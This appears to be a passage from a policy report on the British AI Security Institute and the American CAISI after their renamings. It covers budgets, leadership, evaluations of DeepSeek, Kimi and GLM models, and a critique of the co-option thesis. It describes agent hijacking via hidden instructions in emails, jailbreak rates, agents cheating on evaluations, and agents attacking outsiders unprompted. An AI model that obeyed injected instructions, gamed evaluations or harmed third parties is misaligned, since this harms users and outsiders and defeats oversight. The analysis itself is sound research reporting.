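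A month later the Prime Minister's Office said that the Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This was in addition to £200 million from the previous spending review. The £120 million is presumably part of the £500 million, in which case most of the larger sum will go to defending public services rather than to the institute.

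The institute has over 100 technical staff, according to its website, up from just over 30 in May 2024. Its director was Adam Beaumont in December 2025 and de Zoete by September 2026. That month the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later.

### Which subjects grew and which shrank?

By a rough count, the institute published 29 blog posts from September 2023 until the renaming, and 48 in the 14 months after it. The table sorts them by AISI's own theme labels.

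| Theme | Before 14 February 2025 | 14 February 2025 to 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation (announcements, partnerships, some test results) | 21 | 14 |
| Red team (attacks on safeguards, tests of model behaviour) | 1 | 7 |
| Science of evaluations | 2 | 6 |
| Cyber and autonomous systems | 1 | 5 |
| Control | 0 | 4 |
| Societal resilience | 0 | 4 |
| Engineering | 0 | 3 |
| Human influence | 1 | 2 |
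| Safety cases | 3 | 0 |
| Others | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 48 |

The labels exaggerate the change, because the institute filed its early test results, including those of May 2024, under "organisation". They also hide some topics, such as crime, which is the subject of two of the four posts on societal resilience. A post may announce a conference or summarise a year's research, so the number of posts measures attention more than effort.

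Another 27 posts followed between 24 April and 26 October 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, eight deal with models' own conduct or people's ability to oversee it, and four report on how good models are at cyber-attacks. When the name changed, Meyer had reported the opposite, a shift away from loss of control.

Research on loss of control grew the most of the four founding areas, and research on safeguards also grew. Work on dual-use capabilities continued, but the institute published many more results on cyber than on chemistry and biology, where it keeps most of its methods secret. It did publish two studies of biological AI models in October 2026. In one, it found that removing dangerous material from an open model's training data works as a safeguard, but that further training may undo it.

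In its work on societal impacts, the institute has expanded its research on persuasion, people's use of AI and AI's effects at work, but privacy is almost absent from its blog. No post's title or summary mentions bias or discrimination, even among posts from before February 2025, which suggests that Kyle formally ended work that had already mostly stopped.

"Safety cases" is the only label in the table that disappeared. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The institute still uses the method. It published an example for safeguards against misuse in May 2025, and its control and alignment researchers use sketches of safety cases to find gaps in their arguments. But most of what it publishes shows what models can do or how they behave, and leaves open how much risk would be acceptable.

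## What has the American centre done under its new name?

The American centre's (CAISI's) best-known publications since June 2025 are evaluations of Chinese AI models, a job it did not have as a safety institute. It has also continued to test American models, mostly out of public view. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of models not yet released. The Chinese evaluations are therefore probably not the largest part of its work.

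### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

The White House had asked for these evaluations in the AI Action Plan, and the centre published the first on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best.

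The differences in security were much larger. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent does the attacker's task instead of its user's. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on American frontier models. In the centre's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

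Other parts of the announcement are less convincing. NIST said that DeepSeek lagged on cost, but based this on one American model that did similar work for 35% less on average. Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support a narrower conclusion, that three models from one company had poor security, and within a year the centre had tested a Chinese model that did much better.

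In December 2025 the centre reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes it as the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks that require a model to work as an agent. It was close to the best in mathematics, scoring 93.1% on one set of competition problems, where GPT-5 scored 91.8%, and 84.3% on another, where GPT-5 scored 91.9%.

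The centre also tested Kimi for political bias, as the White House had asked. Researchers asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured what share of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese but 7% in English, so an American company using the model in English would see little of this bias. The centre's 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 did not include this test, which suggests that testing for political bias had become less of a priority.

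The centre also found that Kimi K2 Thinking had fewer than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in the same period. This market research is part of the centre's newer task of tracking international competition.

### How far behind is China?

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, puts the model "about 8 months" behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

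To get its figure, the centre gave each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each test problem *j* a difficulty δⱼ. It assumed that the model solves the problem with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If a model's capability equals a problem's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. The centre found the values that best fitted its results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted them to a points scale. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given problem were more than ten times V4's. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

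The table gives the scores on the nine benchmarks the centre used for V4 itself.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
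| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | Three competition sets | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

V4 matched Opus 4.6, a two-month-old model, in science and was slightly ahead of it in mathematics. The longer lag comes from the other three domains. The centre weighted all five domains equally, so the single test of abstract reasoning counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. Different weights would give a different lag. The cyber score is an estimate from a subset of the problems.

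Still, the centre's figure is more reliable than DeepSeek's. The centre chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it kept PortBench private so developers could not train their models on it. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. And it published a result that Lutnick probably did not want, which was that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, NIST had said that DeepSeek's models cost more.

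In its next evaluation after the V4 report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the Chinese model, from June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from the previous December, and about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, from February. That is a lag of roughly six months overall and four in cyber. The result suggests that Chinese models were gaining ground, whereas The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* had taken the V4 report as a sign that they were losing it.

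### Security tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 also did much better on security than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. The centre tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on it, and none worked. An automated system that searched for new attacks eventually had some success, but it needed more attempts than with other Chinese models and fewer than with American ones.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with cyber-attacks when the malicious purpose was obvious. But it never refused when testers stated no malicious purpose and asked it to build working exploits for known flaws in a web browser. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did.

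In its safeguard comparisons, the centre tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, as the public gets them, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use in its online service. It acknowledged that Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison is fair for judging what a criminal could do, because a criminal can also download the model and remove its safeguards. It is less useful to a company considering buying Z.ai's service.

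The centre and the British institute jointly assessed Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. They published their first results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model came out and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average in the British institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

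Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two bodies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. But it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved this on about 20 of 41 flaws. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two bodies could run, so the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability comes from one benchmark.

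### Agents, measurement and procurement

The centre's work on standards is harder to classify than its model tests. Some of its work on AI agents, such as the hijacking benchmark, is plainly security work because it assumes an attacker. A post on its research blog deals with agents that cheat on evaluations by getting a good score without doing the task as intended. This cheating involves no attacker. It is primarily a measurement problem, but it is also a safety problem because an evaluator who misses it will think the agent more reliable than it is.

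Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, said in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, that evaluators used to check only whether an agent had, for example, booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check and still make a serious mistake along the way that only someone who reads all its steps will notice. AP reported that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

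Two of the centre's technical publications are about measurement in general. NIST's *New Report* introduces guidance on using statistical models to make benchmark results more valid, which the centre wrote with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The other publication collects current practices and problems in monitoring AI systems after deployment. It is the closest the centre has come to safety in the engineers' sense, because monitoring can catch accidental errors as well as attacks.

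In March 2026 the centre agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government. NIST says the agreement is meant to support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, the platform where agencies can try out AI models. This work mainly serves adoption, because testing shows officials which models will work for them and gives them the confidence to buy. The tests could also reveal security flaws, but the agency would decide whether to reject the model.

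The centre also kept working with foreign governments, though Serena Oduro had doubted it would. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* reports that the international network that used to have "safety" in its name has agreed on a list of good practices for automated evaluations. The centre's remit to oppose foreign regulation has evidently not prevented technical cooperation.

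It is hard to judge what NIST's AI consortium has contributed to this work. FedScoop noted in May 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

### Directors and publications in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026 and was out four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House intervened to remove him. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story, says he was abruptly asked to resign. His quick departure is well established, but the motive is less certain, because the claim that it was the administration's feud with Anthropic comes from officials the newspaper did not name.

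His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Department of Energy in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then took over as acting director, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

In June 2026 the White House told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, according to unnamed people in the Wall Street Journal's story. They said the instruction came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and applied while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. Some of Cairncross's colleagues were annoyed because they thought the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The White House did not confirm the instruction, but a spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said that many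 agencies contributed to Trump's AI agenda.

If the White House did impose a complete ban, it did not last. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. Each shows a Chinese model behind American ones, so officials may have seen less reason to withhold these assessments. But in November AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. In late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the top news item on the centre's home page.

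### How much did its tests count?

The centre had only a small part in the government's biggest decision about AI models that summer. In June the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre belongs to that department, but Transformer attributes the decision to "a war of influence" among people close to President Trump. They included his chief of staff Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser.

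Officials reportedly briefed Fall on the model's technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. He later held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the department to restore access. Transformer also found that the centre had little to do with the government's decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These accounts rely partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and Transformer was arguing for a stronger centre.

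Transformer cites one piece of evidence that anyone can check, the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable. They list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This may understate the centre's work, because the centre can test in classified settings and report privately. But the British institute also does secret work and still appears in the documents.

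In October the White House moved closer to running the centre itself. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story, relays a report in The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If that is right, Cairncross already had a recognised role there when he reportedly stopped its publications in June.

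Two unnamed former officials described a looser arrangement to AP, a request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics feared that the White House would soften findings to suit the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, said that by treating model safety as a national security matter, the administration was pushing it into secrecy and neglecting consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Leicht had warned of the same danger in 2025.

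### Ten million dollars or fifteen?

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because not all of them include a government loan. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million of this, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre is spreading over two years. AP counts only the $10 million a year from Congress.

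The comparisons with Britain then agree as well, since both imply that the British institute gets $80 million to $90 million a year. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding, and six times $15 million is $90 million. In a later AP story, which WSOC-TV (2026) published on 30 November, the centre's allocation is about one-eighth of the British budget, and eight times $10 million is $80 million. Neither ratio seems to include the extra £120 million that the British government announced in October, so the gap will probably grow.

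Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. On these figures, the British institute spends up to twice as much per employee, though some of its money goes to outside researchers, for example through the Alignment Project.

The centre has a small budget and a long list of tasks. The AI Action Plan makes over 90 recommendations, and by NIST's own count (2026), more than 25 of them name the agency. Many of these fall to other parts of NIST, but the centre's share includes most of the testing of frontier models.

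### Bills in Congress

The centre still has no basis in law. Its tasks come from Lutnick's statement of June 2025, so he or a successor could change them or close the centre without asking Congress.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved in June 2026, would write the centre and its existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Lawmakers wanted more, according to Transformer's unnamed sources, but a procedural rule kept them to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expected that the centre could use this money to do much the same work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

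Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million, slightly more than the British budget before October. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The centre would therefore become something like a regulator of auditors rather than of developers. The draft also limited the states' power to make their own AI laws more than most Democrats would accept, which nearly ended its chances in the current Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

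The smaller bill calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of energy, state or defence, because the Commerce Department exists to promote growth and may not welcome a finding that a profitable model is dangerous.

More money and a legal mandate would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but they would not oblige anyone to follow its findings. The bill's supporters could reply that a permanent body would attract better staff, whose advice officials would be more likely to take.

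### The second renaming

In late September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). By 12 October the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order accounts for the change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence", but it is unclear who chose the rest of the name, which now puts innovation before standards.

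Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Trump's stated reason for the change, which was that the new term better captured the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". He told reporters that the old one was "a fake word". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the order applies to official communications and other documents without the force of law. Trump could change the centre's name easily because it had never been in a statute. If Congress had put the centre into law under its old name, he probably could not have done so.

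The centre still has the six tasks that Lutnick set out in 2025. NIST's list of them replaces "AI" with "SI", and the other changes are trivial. For example, the centre is now to work with "NIST staff" on securing American dominance of international standards, whereas the U.S. Department of Commerce had previously named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. In this case the name changed for an openly political reason but the remit did not change, so a political motive for the renaming of June 2025 would not prove that the work changed with it.

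Trump's order also did not change the technology's legal definition, though he asked officials to develop a possible new one within 60 days. AI researchers already use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. The centre's new name therefore suggests the most speculative risks in the field, although its instructions are to concentrate on "demonstrable" ones.

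## What does the co-option thesis claim about bodies like these?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) set out the co-option thesis in April 2025, about two months after the British renaming and several weeks before the American one. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf is its chief AI scientist and was to lead work on cyber risk for the British taskforce in 2023. The paper is mainly about the military use of AI. It has one sentence on the British institute and cites the American institute's announcement of the TRAINS Taskforce without discussing it, so applying the thesis to either body takes some inference.

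### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the first atomic bombs and later worked on commercial nuclear power. Starr thought judging the safety of a new technology involved two questions. Experts can estimate the first, which is how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. The second, how much of that risk people should have to live with, depends on what people value, and Starr thought technologists should not decide it in a democracy. He regarded experts making such decisions as a sign of autocracy.

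People can weigh the same amount of harm differently. Starr compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people each disabled for a day. The number of lost days is the same, but the first case is worse if each further day is worse for a person than the last. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations paid too much attention to harm to society as a whole, whereas democracies also considered what happened to each individual.

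A risk threshold expresses the answer as a number. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the everyday risk that people normally accept. He also proposed a stricter design target of one in 100 million, about a hundredth of the minimum risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

An engineer proposed these numbers, so the line between experts and the public is less sharp than it first appears. Khlaaf and West would presumably answer that elected representatives and regulators still had to agree to the limits. By that reasoning, AI companies may also propose thresholds, as long as someone accountable to the public can reject them.

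According to Khlaaf and West, nobody accountable has set such thresholds for AI, so developers and AI safety organisations have done so instead. They say these groups cite an arms race with China and speculative threats to humanity's existence to justify rapid adoption. In their view, speed is then treated as a benefit in itself, even if the systems are too unreliable for the job.

They admit that agreeing on thresholds could take decades. Until then, they want armed forces to keep using their existing safety standards. This is fairly practical, because the US defence department's system safety standard already defines levels of acceptable risk.

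### "Safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming"

Khlaaf and West use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones. They use "safety" as engineers do, to mean freedom from intolerable risk, and object that AI developers often use it to mean alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals people intend) or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, made the same complaint two years earlier, using a self-driving car as an example. The car is required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another driver to brake, accelerate or corner too sharply. A car that always reaches the correct lane does what its makers intended but may still cause a crash on the way.

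The British institute's founding definition of safety covered preventing both deliberate and accidental harm, and was closer to the engineers' definition than to the one Khlaaf criticised. But it did not specify how much harm was tolerable.

A safety case should show that a system meets a threshold set in advance. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind instead uses safety cases to help set a target for how robust its safeguards should be. The company then both chooses the standard and judges whether it has met it. They also criticise Anthropic's plan to argue that a model will not "autonomously" try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe. They say Anthropic does not define these terms precisely or give a probability that anyone could check.

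In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, "red-teaming" usually means trying to get harmful outputs from a model, which its developer then trains it to avoid. Khlaaf and West consider this closer to stress-testing. The UK's AI Safety Institute also used the term in the AI sense, describing red-teaming in February 2024 as having experts interact with a model to test its capabilities and break its safeguards.

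Specialists in safety assurance have since supported part of this criticism. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examined safety cases for frontier AI, including some by researchers at the British institute. In one of these, a claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyber-attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. They also found that most such work concentrates on whether to release a finished model. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout its development, not only because test planes did not crash.

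Feakins and colleagues want AI researchers to improve their safety cases, not abandon them. This may not satisfy Khlaaf and West, who had already criticised an earlier framework, which Ibrahim Habli helped write, for lacking concrete risk thresholds and for leaving "AI advisors" to decide what risk is acceptable.

### From capability tests to military use

Engineers normally verify and validate a system before an armed force uses it. Verification checks that the system meets its safety specifications, and validation checks that it does its intended job in the conditions where people will use it. Both require a stated use. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no certificate covers vehicles in general.

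Khlaaf and West argue that capability evaluations are replacing this work. A developer shows that a model does well on general tests, and officials treat the result as a reason to use the model for intelligence or targeting. But a model that solves difficult puzzles may still translate an intercepted phone call badly. Khlaaf and West report that the Israeli military used foundation models to transcribe and translate such calls in Gaza, and to help identify targets, despite evidence that these models perform poorly in Arabic.

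Khlaaf and West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the US defence department set up to create a framework for evaluating and deploying foundation models. They say it used capability evaluations instead of a framework based on traditional safety practice. The task force ended with the creation of the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and West found few details of how this unit would test systems. They contrast its approach with a warning from the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use because of their security vulnerabilities.

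In their one sentence on the British institute, Khlaaf and West say that other governments, including Britain's, have taken "similar approaches". The comparison is rather loose, because Task Force Lima was working out how the US armed forces could use these models, whereas the British institute's published remit did not include approving military systems. Both relied on capability evaluations but used them to inform different decisions.

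Some links in the argument are also weaker than others. Khlaaf and West show fairly clearly that AI developers use safety terms in unusual ways, and they give examples of armed forces using unreliable models. It is harder to show that the unusual use of safety terms caused armed forces to use these models, because a military that wanted AI badly enough might have bought it whatever anyone meant by "safety". Khlaaf and West do not claim that everyone involved intended this result, and say that the weakening of safety principles may be inadvertent.

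### How many trials would a safety claim need?

Khlaaf and West print a table of safety integrity levels as an example of proper thresholds. Engineers use these levels to grade a safety function by how often it fails when needed. For instance, the hospital whose language model sometimes leaves allergies out of patients' summaries might add a safety function that automatically checks each summary against the original notes. The check would fail if it missed an omission.

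Suppose the model leaves out an allergy in one of every 1,000 summaries that should mention one. If the check misses 1% of these omissions, about one in 100,000 such summaries will reach a doctor without the allergy listed. The check has reduced the risk by a factor of 100, which puts it on the boundary between levels 1 and 2.

The first three columns below come from Khlaaf and West. The last is a standard calculation of the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below each level's upper limit.

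| Safety integrity level | Failures when needed | Risk reduced by a factor of | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | 10–100 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1,000–10,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000–100,000 | 29,956 |

If the check fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 10%, it would pass 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time, so 29 successes are good evidence that the true rate is lower. The number of trials required is roughly 3/*p*, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many. A single failure raises the requirement, and for level 1 the hospital would then need 46 trials with no other failure.

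The trials must also resemble real use. If the hospital tested the check only on neatly typed notes, 30,000 successes would be weak evidence of how well it works on hurried ones.

Suppose a model completes a simulated cyber-attack in three of ten attempts. This measures how often it can do something dangerous under test conditions. It does not show how often the model will fail a user, because the attempts were not a sample of any user's work. Nor are the seven unsuccessful attacks safety failures, since most people would want them to fail. The result is also an imprecise estimate of the model's ability, as it is consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

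A single success shows that a model can carry out the attack, but after ten failed attempts the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and a better prompt or more compute might raise it further. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Capability tests can therefore warn of danger, but they provide little of the reassurance that someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs.

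The calculation makes the older methods look somewhat better than they are. Khlaaf herself explained in 2023 that engineers don't establish software's safety by counting random failures. Hardware wears out at measurable rates, but software usually fails because of a design mistake, and it fails again whenever the same conditions arise. Engineers therefore use stricter methods of building and checking software to reach higher integrity levels.

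She acknowledged that many of these methods do not yet work for AI. A machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so inspecting the design does not reveal how the model will behave. She also wrote that nobody could yet quantify AI's new kinds of failure the way engineers quantify failures in control systems. This weakens her and West's complaint that AI companies give no failure rates. Still, if nobody can show that a model meets a military threshold, the established response would be to keep it out of that role.

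### Do the older methods cover misuse and loss of control?

Someone could accept all of this and still think that Khlaaf and West neglect real dangers. A traditional safety assessment tests whether a system is safe for a stated use. But a criminal may want a model's help with a cyber-attack, and a model that works perfectly may then be more dangerous than one that often fails. Tests of a model's normal performance may also fail to reveal that it deceives its operators. Somebody needs to look for these abilities before a model is released, when its users and their purposes are still largely unknown.

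Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, make a related argument against treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They say that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering, and that useful work on AI risks includes philosophy and proposals for regulation, which are not engineering. They would count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety.

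Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree with Khlaaf and West on a good deal, though they are not replying to them directly. Like Khlaaf and West, they criticise definitions of AI safety that cover only future catastrophes, partly because developers could talk about such catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. They want bias and privacy to count as safety subjects. The two pairs disagree mainly over methods, and even this disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a government could fund philosophical research on deceptive AI and still require an engineering assessment before the army uses a particular system.

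Khlaaf and West answer that misuse is not new, since governments have long dealt with the spread of nuclear technology and with criminals who use ordinary software. They accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations, but say the results still don't identify the hazards of a particular system in a particular setting. That is a good reason not to use a cyber test as proof that a model is fit for a command centre, but not to stop testing for cyber skills, since governments can still use the results to learn how quickly a threat is growing.

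Khlaaf and West are more dismissive of loss of control, because they regard claims about models' autonomy as speculative and impossible to verify. Later events have weakened this part of their case. The British institute has since seen agents attack real outsiders without instructions, although nobody fully lost control of them. Khlaaf and West do worry about people losing control over the use of force, but in their account this would happen because armies rely on inaccurate or insecure systems.

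Older safety methods may also be more adaptable than either side suggests. Feakins and his colleagues outline a safety case whose hazards include a model that deceives its developers and one that helps make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Engineers can record such hazards and argue about how to reduce them, although their probability is still hard to estimate.

Khlaaf had also adapted an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets. For an AI system, she proposed specifying the application, the people involved and how they interact with it, among other things, and then assessing the risks within those limits. This works well for the hospital, which knows what it wants the model to do, but less well for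 the developer of a general-purpose model, who would have to repeat the assessment for each intended use.

Khlaaf's framework also treats bias as a safety hazard, rated by severity and likelihood like any other. In one example, a language model's outputs disproportionately harm some groups, and she rates the possible harm as critical and expects it to occur several times. So when Kyle excluded bias from the British institute's focus, he excluded something that Khlaaf considers part of safety in the engineers' sense. This narrowed the institute's concept of safety further, although most of the process she and West describe had happened earlier.

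### Tests that are not certificates

Another objection is that the institutes never offered capability tests as proof of safety. The UK AI Security Institute was never meant to declare any system safe. In October 2024 it said the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, and the following month its leaders, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that its tests were not "government safety certificates". It seems unfair to blame the people who ran a test if an official misuses the result despite these warnings.

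Khlaaf and West answer that misused terms can mislead the people who rely on them. When a developer uses "safety case" for something that does not meet the usual standard, a defence official responsible for managing risk may assume that it does, and might then approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety". A disclaimer on the institute's website would not necessarily prevent this, because the official may see only the developer's summary of the test.

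The British institute's own language gives this answer some support. Ilott and Leung rejected the idea of certificates, but in the same article they wrote of becoming the leading authority on "the science of assessing model safety". They were less careful in describing what their tests measured overall than in what they said about individual models. Someone who read only the broader claim could easily think that a model with good results was safe.

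They also reported that the institute was working with industry, academics and other governments to define specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This partly answers the complaint that nobody was setting limits, and elected governments were involved. But a capability threshold marks the point at which a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, not how much remaining risk is tolerable. Companies were also helping to write the limits their own models would be subject to, which is close to what Khlaaf and West object to.

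The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* made a more modest criticism in May 2024, while the British institute was still called a safety institute. It says the British institute's approach was failing to provide "appropriate assurance" that AI systems are safe. The paper recommends evaluating AI in particular settings, with the regulators of each sector, and replacing voluntary access with legal powers. This would supply some of the missing context, and general tests for dangerous capabilities could continue.

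### Would unchanged work refute the thesis?

The co-option thesis and the continuity reading largely agree about dates, though they might seem to contradict each other. Khlaaf published her first criticism of AI's safety vocabulary in March 2023, a month before the British government created the taskforce. The documents that she and West criticise include Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 and a March 2024 paper on AI safety cases. They cite an August 2024 post on safety cases even in their sentence on the British institute, alongside the press release about the new name.

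If the institutes were already testing capabilities in place of safety in 2024, the co-option thesis suggests they would continue. Evidence that they ran the same kinds of tests before and after the renamings therefore supports the continuity reading but does not refute the thesis. It counts only against the separate claim that the renamings caused the institutes to abandon an earlier engineering approach. Hogarth's statement that the British institute had focused on security from the start could even support Khlaaf and West's argument.

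The same reasoning limits how much the renamings can confirm the thesis. Khlaaf and West did not predict either one. The British renaming had already happened, but they did not make the new name part of their argument, although AI Now responded to it in a separate statement. The American renaming came too late for them to discuss.

Part of Khlaaf and West's argument would lead us to expect governments to keep the old name. If "safety" reassures defence officials by suggesting that a system has met a strict standard, people who want rapid military adoption have a reason to keep using the word. But Khlaaf and West also offer a possible reason for politicians to drop it. They argue that AI developers had separated "safety" from its older meaning, which allowed JD Vance to dismiss it as hand-wringing. In the same passage of his speech, Vance called for reliable power plants, which depend on safety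 engineering. A government that had come to associate the word with speculation might well expect to lose nothing by removing it.

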